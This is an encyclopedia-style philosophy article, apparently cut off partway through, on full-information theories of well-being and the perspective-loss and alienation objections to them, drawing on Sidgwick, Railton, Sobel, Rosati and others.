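# Alienation and perspective-loss objections to full-information accounts of value

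## What full-information accounts of value say and why people hold them

A full-information account is a theory of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. On such an account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. Well-being is separate from moral goodness, since a cruel life might go well for the person leading it, and doing the right thing can leave someone worse off. The main rival theories are hedonism, on which only enjoyment is good for people in itself, and objective-list theories, on which things like friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them.

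Henry Sidgwick developed a version of the account in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed others in the twentieth. Since the late 1980s, critics have raised two objections to the fully informed person the account imagines. The perspective-loss objection is that no single mind could hold, or fairly compare, the points of view of different lives. The alienation objection is that someone with full information would differ so much from the actual person that her wants would lack authority for that person. Both objections concern features that philosophers added to the account one at a time to fix problems in simpler versions.

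### From wanting to informed wanting to advice

Most people suppose that they want things because the things are good. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), ran it the other way: what a man desires is what he calls good. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, puts the appeal of this reversal down to despair, since philosophers had failed again and again to find a notion of goodness that owed nothing to desire. In its simplest form the resulting theory is:

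(A) Something is good for a person if and only if she desires it.

A person's good can't be whatever she wants, because her desires can rest on false beliefs. A thirsty woman may want to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is water, when it is bleach and would seriously harm her.

A desire theorist might answer that she really wants water and wants the glass only as a means to it, so that the theory should count only what people want for its own sake. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, has a case that survives this restriction. Someone is dying for a slice of cherry pie, and wants it for its own sake, without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Ignorance can hide goods as well as harms. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple, though he would love the taste if he tried it. His indifference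 hardly shows that pineapple would do nothing for him. So the next version consults an informed desire:

(B) Something is good for a person if and only if she would desire it, given full information about it and its consequences.

Once the woman learns about the bleach, she stops wanting the glass. The pie case does not strictly require idealizing, though. Heathwood thinks a defender of the simple theory can call the pie good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because eating it would frustrate so many of his later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This reply has the advantage of not relying on a guess that the informed man would lose his appetite. Still, the standard response has been to idealize, and those who do so soon find that (B) requires too little.

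Shemmer runs through what it leaves out. Facts about one option may be of little use without facts about the alternatives (a complaint he is not sure is sound). A person may receive information and lack the capacity to take it in. Or she may be choosing between two films, have read everything about both and understood it all, and still not know what effect either would have on her. Only someone who sees the films knows that. And she has to reason properly from what she has learned and from her other desires. Adding these requirements yields:

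(C) Something is good for a person if and only if she would desire it once she had full information about every life open to her, could understand that information, had experienced all of those lives, and was instrumentally rational.

The person who meets these conditions is the fully informed self, and the person as she is now is the actual self. Instrumental rationality requires only fitting means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Heathwood's statement of the informed theory similarly restricts the information to non-evaluative facts about what would happen and what it would be like. If the fully informed self also knew what was good for her, the account would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

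The fully informed self knows so much that her wants may not match the actual self's needs. Suppose a woman would like to see a film this evening but does not know when it starts. Clearly, she would benefit from looking up the times. But her fully informed self already knows them and so has no desire to look them up. (C) therefore implies that looking them up has no value for the actual woman.

The same problem arises for tastes and ambitions. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, grants that fully appreciating caviar might make him want it, but says "you would do me no favour" by serving it to him now, while his palate is untrained. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and felt the joy of proving hard theorems. That self's desire to prove more theorems has little to do with what would make the labourer's life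 good.

The usual repair changes the question put to the fully informed self:

(D) Something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her situation, would want her to want it.

Now the fully informed self acts as an ideal advisor. She has no use for the film times, but she would want her ignorant counterpart to look them up. Griffin's advisor can enjoy caviar himself while wanting Griffin not to have it. Shemmer objects that (D) gives the advisor no standard for adjusting her own wants to fit someone else's circumstances.

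Most accounts also count only some of what the informed self wants. A soldier who knows exactly what he is doing may want to throw himself on a grenade to save his friends, but it doesn't follow that the explosion is good for him. Sobel says it has proved difficult to specify which wants should count.

### Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton

The accounts that philosophers have actually given do not line up neatly with these formulas, and they idealize different things.

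In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked what "good" would have to mean if it were defined through desire. He proposed defining it as what a person would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. He didn't define it as whatever people actually desire, because they often get what they want and find it disappointing. The emotional part of the forecast is demanding, because a man can know that retirement will bring long free afternoons without having any idea how they will feel. Sidgwick did not ultimately endorse this view, but it became the model for people who did.

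Rawls gave one such account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he applied it to whole plans of life. On his view, a person's good is the plan he would choose after careful reflection if he knew the relevant facts and grasped what carrying out each plan would be like. Rawls also supplied an awkward test case, a man of great intellectual talent whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. An informed-desire theorist can hope that vivid information about other lives would change the man's aim, but as Heathwood observes, it is hard to see why it must. If he would still have the aim, the account implies that counting grass is what is good for him.

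Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is closer to a procedure a person could carry out. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though all it takes from clinical practice is the confrontation with facts and logic. A person repeatedly calls to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. The desire is rational if it survives this exposure. For example, a smoker might make herself dwell on what smoking is doing to her lungs each time she reaches for a cigarette. If her craving would fade under this treatment, it fails the test. Brandt's test is therefore close to (B), because it depends on what the person herself would still want and involves no advisor.

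The advisor comes from Railton. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) starts with an actual individual, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. The result is A+ (A-plus). We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's position. The account does not rely on what A+ wants for himself, because his position is very different from A's. For instance, A+ presumably wants no more knowledge, because there is none left for him to get, but A might be much better off with more.

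Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is not only homesick but also dehydrated, a common condition in tourists that introspection often fails to detect. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would quickly improve his condition and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find them. He might well therefore want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least want to act as though he wanted them. On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie even though he has no desire for them, and milk is not.

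Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, but Tad's wants better matched his interests. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain the difference, because Lonnie would have felt no better even if he had convinced himself that milk was what he needed. Railton takes this as a reason to treat a person's good as a real feature of the world that exists whatever anybody thinks about it and affects how people fare. People who act on wants that fit their interests tend to end up more satisfied, which over time can help shape what they want.

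Lonnie is an easy case, though, because he and Lonnie-Plus both want Lonnie to feel better and disagree only about which drink would achieve that. The example doesn't show what to think when full information changes a person's ends, as it did for the labourer's mathematical counterpart. Railton accepts some uncomfortable implications of the account. He allows that some people may be made in such a way that rather unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather criticize such ends as immoral or philistine than deny that they could be part of anyone's good.

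### Making something good, or showing that it is

Suppose Lonnie-Plus, after taking in every fact, still wanted Lonnie to want the milk. On the constitutive use of idealized judgment, that judgment is what makes something good for Lonnie, so milk is good for him and there is no further fact that Lonnie-Plus has overlooked. The evidential use treats the judgment only as a fallible sign of what is good, so clear liquids may still be the better drink. In that case, something went wrong in constructing Lonnie-Plus.

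Sobel holds that on a subjective account of well-being, the right sort of desire must ground the truth about what is good for someone, not merely track it. Economists came to give ordinary preferences this grounding role. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists in states of consciousness, and he used people's desires, measured in turn by money, only to measure it. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences.

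A good deal depends on whether a full-information account is used to define a person's good or to find out what it is. A definition has to give an answer wherever there is a fact about her good, so it is in serious trouble if the fully informed self is impossible or gives two answers, whereas a method only has to be right often enough for the purpose. The same questions arise for HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined arrangement in which a human answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who each have the same help. They arise because anyone who uses HCH to learn what is good for her is relying on an improved version of her own judgment.

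Railton is harder to classify than his reputation suggests, because he denies that Lonnie-Plus's wants make it true that Lonnie has an interest in clear liquids. He holds that facts about Lonnie make it true, namely his dehydration, his constitution, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the drinks he can get. Railton compares the case to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist would put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth because the chance is one fifth, and the physicist's opinion has no effect on the uranium. Likewise, Lonnie-Plus wants what he does because of what is in Lonnie's interest.

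That sounds like the evidential use. But Railton also picks out the relevant facts as those Lonnie-Plus would draw on in forming his view, and nothing else in the account determines which facts about Lonnie matter to his good. So the account still relies on the idealized self to pick out these facts. Railton hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could one day do this instead, making the imaginary individual unnecessary. Nobody has such a theory, so for now an argument that the fully informed self is incoherent would also weaken his account.

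### The case for the view

The main appeal of full-information accounts is that they tie a person's good to what can motivate her but allow her to be wrong about what is good for her.

The appeal of the tie to motivation is clearest in cases where it is missing. *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, by James Fanciullo, describes Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be strange to insist that these things were good for her in themselves on the grounds that work, family and religion are good for most people. In a passage that philosophers quote on this point, from his other 1986 paper, "Facts and Values", Railton wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. To imagine that it might fail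 to engage him in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". This demand rests on internalism about a person's good, the view that something can be good for a person only if she could care about it.

Railton's condition that the person be rational and aware keeps internalism from leading back to the simple theory, even though nothing engages people more reliably than what they already want. Her good can be connected to what she would care about if she saw her situation clearly, so internalism can accommodate the examples of the bleach, the pie and the milk. A good also need not feel alien to her just because she does not yet want it. Sobel points out that parents tell children to try something because they might like it, and that travellers ask locals which restaurants are good. It would be very odd to refuse to ask on the grounds that any desire formed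 on a stranger's information would be foreign to oneself.

Learning about our idealized wants also seems to have some effect on our actual ones. Take a man who desires something and begins to doubt that it is good for him. He probably suspects that he knows too little about it, or that one or two striking features have carried him away. His doubt would ease if he learned that he would still want himself to want it with full information, and grow if he learned that he would not. Railton does not claim that logic requires either reaction. He says the connection may be "merely psychological", and psychology is the right place to look for it if a theory builds value out of natural facts about people.

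Robert Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, finds desire accounts attractive partly because they explain why a person's well-being is good for that person, given that getting what she wants matters to her. Heathwood mentions that such theories fit into a scientific picture of the world and need no separate realm of values. They can also account for much of what is plausible in rival theories. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why these look like universal goods. If someone truly has no interest in one of them, it is at least as plausible that she would gain nothing from it as that she would benefit.

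Internalism probably supports the argument less than its popularity suggests. Fanciullo thinks Railton's remark is true in a modest sense, that a thing cannot be good for someone who has no positive feeling in connection with it, and that everyone, including hedonists and objective-list theorists, should accept this. If the remark instead requires a person to value the thing itself, it seems to imply that nothing is good for a baby or a cat. So the remark counts against theories that would prescribe Ann her job and family regardless of her feelings, but it does not by itself favor the full-information account over the remaining theories.

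A defender therefore needs a reason to idealize desires with information in particular. David Lewis (2009) offers one in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. For Lewis, values are roughly the things that people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when people have imaginative acquaintance with a thing, which means picturing it fully and accurately enough to know what having it would be like. He appeals to ordinary practice. A woman who wonders whether to move to the country tries to imagine the winters there, the quiet, and the drive to the nearest shop, and she trusts her desire more once she has done so. Matters of taste fit the pattern too, since people readily let desire settle which of two dishes is better for them when they have excellent access to what each dish is like.

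People do imagine things carefully when judging their value, but this practice does not show that idealized judgment is what makes things valuable. They might do it because it helps them detect value that is already there. David Enoch reads the practice this way when he asks why someone who grounds value in desire should idealize desires at all.

Sobel replies that information shows a person what her options are really like. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. In a sense, she desires an imagined marriage to a man who resembles him, not the marriage she would actually have. A desire she would keep or form if she understood an option accurately is more truly a desire for that option, and this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they never really wanted something. If desire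 is to ground a person's good, the relevant desires are those that are actually about her options. Sobel can say this without a prior list of what is good for her.

He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order of tasting so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whichever comes first. They can also run the test double-blind. These precautions are meant to give her a more accurate impression of how each flavour tastes, and nobody has to know or decide beforehand which flavour ought to win. The procedure reveals plain facts about what the experience is like.

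Sobel offers the test only to show that a procedure can be principled without aiming at a known answer, and it does show that. It supports less when the options are lives. Someone tasting ice cream presumably wants enjoyment from the start, so, as Sobel himself worries, the tasting can seem only to inform her about how to get it. Choosing between a religious life and a career in the theatre may also involve deciding which ends to pursue.

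Another rationale is that a person with more true beliefs is more rational, and so a better one to consult. Sobel sets it aside because it does not match what defenders of the view have asked for. Lewis wanted accurate powers of imagination but did not require knowledge of every truth, and Bernard Williams, whose parallel account concerns reasons for action, required only the absence of false beliefs. They wanted an accurate forecast of the options. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this forecasting rationale to the extent that it cannot ensure such a forecast. Accurate forecasts are easy for ice cream, since a spoonful of each flavour is enough, but the full-information account needs them for whole lives.

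## The objection that no single mind could compare the lives open to a person

Imagine that Ruth, at nineteen, could either enter a contemplative convent, where she would spend most of her life in silence and prayer, or become an actress and spend much of it in front of audiences. On a full-information account, the better life for Ruth is the one her fully informed self would want her to want. Call that self Ruth-Plus, after Railton's Lonnie-Plus. Ruth-Plus has to know what each life would be like for Ruth to live well enough to compare the two fairly. The perspective-loss objection is that no single mind could do this.

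The best-known version comes from Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Sobel later defended the practice of idealizing desires, but here he concluded that the full-information approach is "unworkable". His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ruth-Plus's wants can settle what is good for Ruth only if Ruth-Plus accurately judges every life that Ruth could lead.
2. Nobody can accurately judge certain lives without experiencing them, so descriptions will not always be enough.
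3. Living one life can change how a person experiences the next, so Ruth-Plus can't simply live all the lives in sequence.
4. The best remaining method is for her to forget each life before she starts another and to recover all the memories at the end.
5. This method fails too, because she would look back on the lives from a standpoint very unlike the ones from which she lived them, and because the process might drive her insane.
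6. So Ruth-Plus's wants can't settle what is good for Ruth.

Sobel also worried that a person has many idealized selves who may disagree, and that a perfected self might think her ordinary counterpart better off dead. The argument above does not depend on either objection.

### Descriptions, sequences and forgetting

On what Sobel calls the report model, Ruth-Plus learns about the lives from descriptions, which can be as long and accurate as anyone likes. She could read the convent's timetable, the diaries of the women who lived there, and a complete account of their brain activity. Sobel thinks that some lives contain things no description would convey to someone who had never experienced them. Ruth-Plus might read that the silence stops feeling empty after a few years, and still have no idea what that is like. Philosophers dispute whether she would be missing anything that matters for judging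 a life. But Sobel needs only the claim that descriptions leave out something that matters in some lives, since even one such life leaves a gap in a ranking that has to cover every life open to Ruth.

The alternative is the experiential model, on which Ruth-Plus lives the lives herself. In its serial version, she lives them one after another, remembering the earlier ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates a problem with this using a case in which every life includes the year 1963. The news of John F. Kennedy's assassination will shock her the first time she hears it, but in later lives she will know it is coming, so she will not experience the year as the person whose life it is would.

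Living through a career changes a person more than learning a fact does. If Ruth-Plus enters the convent after forty years of acting, she may hear the liturgy as a performance, notice how well each sister projects, and experience silence as the absence of an audience. Ruth would enter at nineteen, having never performed for an audience. Reversing the order raises the same problem, because Ruth-Plus would then start acting with the habits of a nun. If her memories affect how she experiences a life, she is not experiencing the life that is open to Ruth, and if they don't, it is hard to see in what sense she has them.

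Novelty is the clearest example of an experience that a fully informed person would lack. Baker gives a short version of the objection in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*: if someone already knows everything, nothing can surprise her or be new to her, so she lacks knowledge of what surprise and novelty are like.

The amnesia version of the experiential model remedies this sort of interference between lives, much as ice cream testers cleanse the palate between flavours. Campbell compares it to dreaming. The dreamer takes the dream for reality and has no idea that she has ever lived otherwise, but when she wakes she vividly recalls it along with her earlier dreams and can tell all of them apart from her waking life. Ruth-Plus would live as a nun without knowing that she had been an actress, and as an actress without knowing that she had been a nun. By the end she would have had exactly the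 experiences that Ruth would have had in each life. Sobel objects to this version because he doubts that she could use this evidence, not because he thinks it is incomplete.

### When the memories come back

Suppose that in the convent life Ruth spends an afternoon in her fifties mending altar linen and is completely content. Her contentment depends on what she believes the work is for, and on not wanting to do anything else. When Ruth-Plus recovers her memories, she can recall the afternoon in every detail, but she can also recall performing to full houses and being a woman who found religion faintly absurd. The afternoon may now strike her as a touching waste of time, or the applause may seem childish by comparison. Either way, she is reacting to the convent life while remembering many others, and Ruth would have none of those other memories while living it.

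A better memory does not obviously help Ruth-Plus. She can remember that she was content, how strongly she felt it and what prompted it, without sharing the outlook that made contentment the natural response. Similarly, people who reread letters they wrote at sixteen can remember an infatuation without wanting the boy again. Perfect recall doesn't seem to settle whether the sixteen-year-old or the adult is the better judge of what the infatuation was worth, and Ruth-Plus has to answer questions of this kind.

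Sobel also worries that the amnesia version might drive Ruth-Plus mad. She would get back the memories of every life Ruth could lead, not just two, including marriages to different people, children who exist in one life and not in the next, and many deaths. That might leave her unfit to advise anyone. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, since the account already stipulates that she reasons without error. But whoever survives the process must also be enough like Ruth to serve as a standard for Ruth's good. If anyone that similar would go mad, requiring sanity leaves no suitable advisor.

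This seems the weaker half of the case against the amnesia version. It rests on a guess about how an ordinary human mind would cope, but Railton's advisor has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A mind that can take in the laws of nature and every fact about Ruth's circumstances may well be able to take in several thousand childhoods. But a defender who relies on these powers makes Ruth-Plus less like Ruth, and so has to face the alienation objection sooner. The worry about standpoints is harder to stipulate away, because Ruth-Plus still has to look back from some particular standpoint, however sane she is and however much she can take in.

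### How accurate the advisor has to be

The argument relies heavily on its first premise, which requires that Ruth-Plus make no mistakes. The later steps show only that she could go wrong, because descriptions might leave something out, earlier lives might affect how she sees later ones, and recovered memories might mislead her. They don't show that she would rank the convent and the stage incorrectly. If she is allowed some error, any of the three methods might be good enough.

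The demand for an infallible judge also looks suspicious because it would rule out so much. Someone who has done two jobs cannot guarantee that she has correctly judged which suited her better, but most people would still accept her opinion. Any procedure for answering hard questions will sometimes fail, so if that were enough to discredit a theory, it would also count against the theories that compete with full-information accounts.

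How far a defender can relax the premise depends on how she uses Ruth-Plus's verdict. If she treats it only as evidence of Ruth's good, there is no difficulty, because evidence can be useful without being perfect. If she holds that the verdict constitutes Ruth's good, it can't miss some further fact about that good, but Ruth-Plus can still be wrong about what the convent is like. By the reasoning in Sobel's later defence of idealizing, if Ruth-Plus rejects the convent because of a distorted memory of it, her desire does not really concern the convent that Ruth could enter.

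A constitutive theorist could say that Ruth's good is whatever Ruth-Plus would want given the most accurate picture she could get. That would abandon the requirement of full information. It also may not settle what Ruth's good is, since the amnesia version and a very good set of reports might both count as the most accurate picture available and yet lead Ruth-Plus to different conclusions. The reply from fallibility therefore almost completely defends using idealized judgment as evidence of a person's good, but it does much less to defend the claim that such judgment constitutes that good.

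### Ranking lives in pairs

Campbell tries to show that the amnesia version would work well enough, at least for one purpose. His fully informed self can enter any life open to the actual person as often as she likes, and while there she forgets everything else. She compares the lives two at a time. The more satisfying life in each pair gets two points and the other gets none. If she can't confidently say which is more satisfying after repeated visits, she calls them roughly equal and each gets one. The lives are then ranked by their total points.

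The points are needed because two lives can each be roughly equal to a third without being roughly equal to each other. Suppose Ruth could also run a village school. Ruth-Plus might be unable to rank the convent against the school, or the school against the stage, yet be sure that the convent was more satisfying than the stage. The convent then scores three points, the school two and the stage one. Campbell claims only that the result would be much more reliable than the comparisons people already trust, not that it would be perfectly precise.

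He illustrates these with ice cream. Someone who samples thirty-one flavours may think she knows which she liked best, but her mood, how much she had already eaten and even a flavour's name could have affected the result. By the end she may have forgotten what the fifth one was like, and tasting it again doesn't help much because she is now fuller. Ruth-Plus, however, can return to the original experience exactly as it was. This also answers Don Loeb's objection that repetition would make the fully informed self bored or bitter, since the amnesia makes her experience each visit as if it were the first.

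Campbell adds that different judges should agree. If two people have exactly the same experiences of strawberry and chocolate, and enjoy the chocolate less, both should say that strawberry was better. He thinks the same holds for lives, because the satisfaction is already in the experience and the judge only has to notice it. He even suggests that a laboratory rat might manage the task by pressing levers. On this view, Ruth-Plus should judge the afternoon with the altar linen by how satisfying it was at the time, even though she now finds it a bit sad. She can revisit it if she is unsure.

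This works because Campbell assumes that every life has a place on a single scale of felt satisfaction. If the convent is higher on that scale than the school, and Ruth-Plus is equally sensitive to differences all along the scale, then the convent also beats any life that the school clearly beats, so it can't finish with fewer points than the school. When Ruth-Plus says that two lives are roughly equal, it is because the gap between them is too small for her to detect.

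But a full-information account depends on what Ruth-Plus would *want* for Ruth, a question Campbell deliberately leaves aside. He points out that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and hopes that most people would not want it for themselves even with full information. Ruth-Plus could agree that the convent was more satisfying and still want the stage for Ruth, perhaps because she thinks that acting matters more. Such a preference need not rest on any scale. If she can't decide which life she wants for Ruth, there may be no hidden difference that further visits would reveal. Nor is there reason to expect different judges to agree, as Campbell accepts in the case of Railton's account. His ranking answers the claim that nobody could compare how lives feel well, but it does not show that anyone could form the preference on which the full-information account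 relies.

### An advisor with every character

Sobel's argument concerns how Ruth-Plus could get her information. Connie Rosati, in her 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asked what kind of person could use that information. She argued that the idea of an ideal advisor is incoherent.

Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains Rosati's argument through a contrast with ice cream. Someone who picks licorice over peach has the same palate before and after, and that palate makes licorice the better choice for her. But if she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, she is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. An obtuse woman might freely tell her friends what is wrong with them and never notice how they take it. An advisor has to feel for the friends to appreciate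 how this hurts them, but she has to be someone who doesn't feel for them to appreciate how untroubled such a life is from the inside. According to Rosati, an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own left with which to prefer either.

Noggle, building on Rosati, explains why it is difficult for a defender to avoid this problem by giving the advisor one sensible character. Someone who is too shy to enjoy life as a singer may be missing something that would be good for her, and full-information accounts are meant to correct for that sort of limitation. So the advisor should not be held back by shyness, but it is unclear which traits she should have instead. If Noggle became more spiritual, a life of asceticism and meditation might appeal to him, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for an M.B.A. Traits have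 no test of correctness comparable to truth for beliefs, unless one already has a view about which lives are good. An account that avoids assuming such a view therefore seems to require an advisor who considers every option from the standpoint of every character, education and outlook the person could come to have.

Ruth-Plus will presumably favour the convent if she compares the lives with a nun's faith and patience, and the stage if she compares them with an actress's hunger for attention, so choosing a character for her comes close to choosing the answer. She could adopt each character in turn, but then she would have one preference as a nun and another as an actress. If she has no character, it is unclear why she would prefer anything.

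Shemmer gives a shorter version of the argument he finds in both Sobel and Rosati. To compare how an event would seem from conflicting points of view, a person would have to occupy all of them at once, but occupying one excludes the others. He thinks this argument succeeds against the usual statement of the full-information view, but that one version of Railton's account can escape it.

The weak step in Shemmer's summary is the claim that Ruth-Plus must occupy the points of view all at once. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people compare those without trouble. If Ruth-Plus has a good enough memory, she can take the lives one at a time. Real people do something like this. A woman who leaves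 a convent at forty and becomes an actress is not a perfect judge of the two lives, but it would be silly to say she can't compare them.

Campbell also considers a version of Rosati's problem that concerns memory. Suppose that the advisor is obtuse whenever she is not inside one of the lives. She may live as a deeply sympathetic woman and then, on waking, fail to see why the things that moved her had mattered. Campbell replies that living so many other lives would probably make her less obtuse. He adds that a person's traits affect her memory mostly through what she notices at the time. If someone else could live through his dinner with friends exactly as he did, she would be struck by the dessert and the unexpected kindness that struck him, whatever she would have noticed at her own dinner. The second reply is persuasive about what Ruth-Plus would remember, but the first amounts to saying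 that the process would change her character, and Rosati's argument starts from that claim.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that the changes full information would make to a person's motivation are beneficial. This is plausible for the obtuse advisor, who now notices things about other people that she used to miss. It is less clear what it would mean for Ruth. If living all those lives leaves Ruth-Plus without religious faith, a nun will think she can no longer see what the convent is for, and an atheist will think she has got over a mistake. We could call the change beneficial only if we had the standard for good traits that Noggle could not find.

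Beaulieu also suggests treating a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of her motivation, which looks more promising. If Ruth at nineteen already hopes to become less concerned with other people's opinion of her, Ruth-Plus can judge the lives by that ideal of Ruth's. How much this settles depends on how definite Ruth's ideals are and whether they would survive forty years of each life.

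Noggle proposes instead to reach a verdict by the strength of the advisor's preferences. If an ideal observer would prefer one thing to another, then the desire for the first is more ideal. This works if there is one observer with one set of preferences, but that is what is in doubt. If we instead collect the preferences Ruth would have under every possible character and pick the strongest, fervent characters will have an unfair advantage. A zealous convert may want the cloister more intensely than a mild and sensible woman wants anything, but it doesn't follow that the cloister is better for Ruth.

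Norlin concludes that Rosati does not really show that an ideal advisor is impossible, and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to "vexing problems". That seems right as a criticism of the word "incoherent". Rosati's argument does not rule out a mind that remembers every life and still has a character, and a person who has lived in several very different ways is a modest example of one. But it does show that many such minds are possible and that being fully informed does not pick out any one of them. A theorist who says that Ruth's good *is* what Ruth-Plus would want still has to say which character Ruth-Plus has, and give a reason that does not presuppose an answer about the convent.

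### Whether a fully informed self could deliberate

Suppose that someone solves this problem and gives Ruth-Plus a settled character and a perfect memory. Baker has an argument that would threaten her anyway. Its official target is the kind of theory that Michael Smith holds, on which a person has most reason to do whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of her would do or advise. The argument has three premises:

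1. If an agent is certain that she will do something, and her certainty does not come from her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about at least one possible action.
3. An omniscient agent has this kind of certainty about everything she will do.

It follows that no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient.

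The restriction in the first premise matters. A woman who has just decided to audition tomorrow may be certain that she will, which isn't odd, because her certainty comes from her decision. But if she instead learns from a complete scan of her brain and the laws of psychology that she will audition, there seems to be no point in asking herself whether to do it. An omniscient agent would always have evidence of this second kind, even if she had also deliberated.

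One objection is that this confuses what will happen with what must happen, since the woman may know that she will audition and also know that she is free not to. Baker answers with a short proof that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would have to reason like a fatalist. Let *p* be the claim that she performs some intentional action, and let □*p* mean that *p* is true in every outcome she has the power to bring about from now on. If *p* is true, she believes it, and she also believes that it depends on her deciding to act. She can't choose to give up these beliefs, because she is certain of them and her evidence for them doesn't come from deliberating. Nor can a coherent mind hold them and decide to do something else. An ordinary person might do so through wishful thinking or panic, but a perfectly rational agent is subject to neither, so she lacks the power to decide otherwise.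 Only luck could then bring about an alternative, and if *p* is true, it doesn't. Hence *p* → □*p*, which means that she can do only what she will do.

The second premise is easier to resist. Railton argues that conscious deliberation is a failsafe that corrects unreflective responses when they go wrong. Someone whose responses never go wrong would have no use for it. Baker replies that Smith in particular can't say this, because in Smith's theory an ideal agent's motives must withstand informed reflection, or remain rational across a wide range of circumstances. The first requirement calls for deliberation, and the second gives the agent a reason to keep deliberation as a failsafe.

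Baker explicitly leaves open whether a version of the argument works against accounts of a person's good such as Railton's. There is some reason to think these accounts are less vulnerable to it, because Ruth-Plus isn't choosing between the convent and the stage for herself. She may know for certain that Ruth will become an actress and still wish that Ruth wanted the convent, since people can want things they know won't happen. The difficulty returns if she is supposed to work out what to want for Ruth by reflecting, because she would already know what she was going to conclude.

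A defender can say that no reflection is required. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, for instance, works by exposure to the facts, and Baker allows that a theory of this kind might avoid the argument. In Baker's view, however, information then seems to act on the desire merely as a cause, and it is not obvious why the result should count as a rational improvement. This may not matter much for a smoker who dwells on the state of her lungs, since she probably wanted to be healthy all along. But Ruth's choice is partly about which ends to have. If remembering forty years in a convent simply makes Ruth-Plus want that life for Ruth, and Ruth-Plus never considers whether it is worth wanting, Ruth learns what those years do to a person's desires but may still wonder whether to trust those desires.

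## The objection that a fully informed self would be a stranger

Suppose Ruth-Plus exists, has a settled character and a perfect memory, and has compared the convent with the stage fairly. She wants Ruth to want the convent. Ruth, at nineteen, may still wonder why she should care what Ruth-Plus wants. The alienation objection is that Ruth may have no reason to care, because someone with Ruth-Plus's experience is too unlike her to speak for her.

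Rosati raised this objection in the same 1995 paper in which she called the ideal advisor incoherent. For this objection, she granted that the advisor is possible and asked what authority it would have.

### An advisor who minds different things

Her example is again the obtuse woman who tells her friends what is wrong with them. We can call her Nora. Since her advisor has to feel for the friends, Nora-Plus doesn't merely know more than Nora. She minds things that Nora doesn't mind, and she may want Nora to hold her tongue. Going by Norlin's summary, the argument is roughly this:

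1. Something can be good for Nora only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. Nobody can fully appreciate Nora's options without emotional capacities that Nora may lack.
3. An advisor with those capacities may want things for Nora that leave Nora cold, and Nora may be just as indifferent to the fact that the advisor wants them.
4. So the advisor's wants do not settle what is good for Nora.

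Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary version of her who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to. Rosati thinks Nora is in much the same position.

The fully informed self of Lonnie, Railton's traveller, was not a stranger to him, because Lonnie would act at once on the news that he was dehydrated. Nora could also act on some of what her fully informed self, Nora-Plus, knows. If she heard that her friends were about to stop inviting her, she might keep quiet out of self-interest. The objection applies when the case for tact rests on something that Nora-Plus can feel and Nora can't, such as what it is like to be close to people whose feelings register with her.

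Norlin wonders whether the chocolate comparison is a good one. That depends on whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them, which he calls an empirical question and does not try to answer. The comparison does seem unfair. Nobody regards an obsession with chocolate as an improvement, whereas Nora-Plus acquired her empathy by learning what Nora's options are like, and most people would at least be curious about her opinion. But a full-information account is supposed to hold for everyone, so Rosati needs only one Nora who hears the whole story and still doesn't care what Nora-Plus wants for her.

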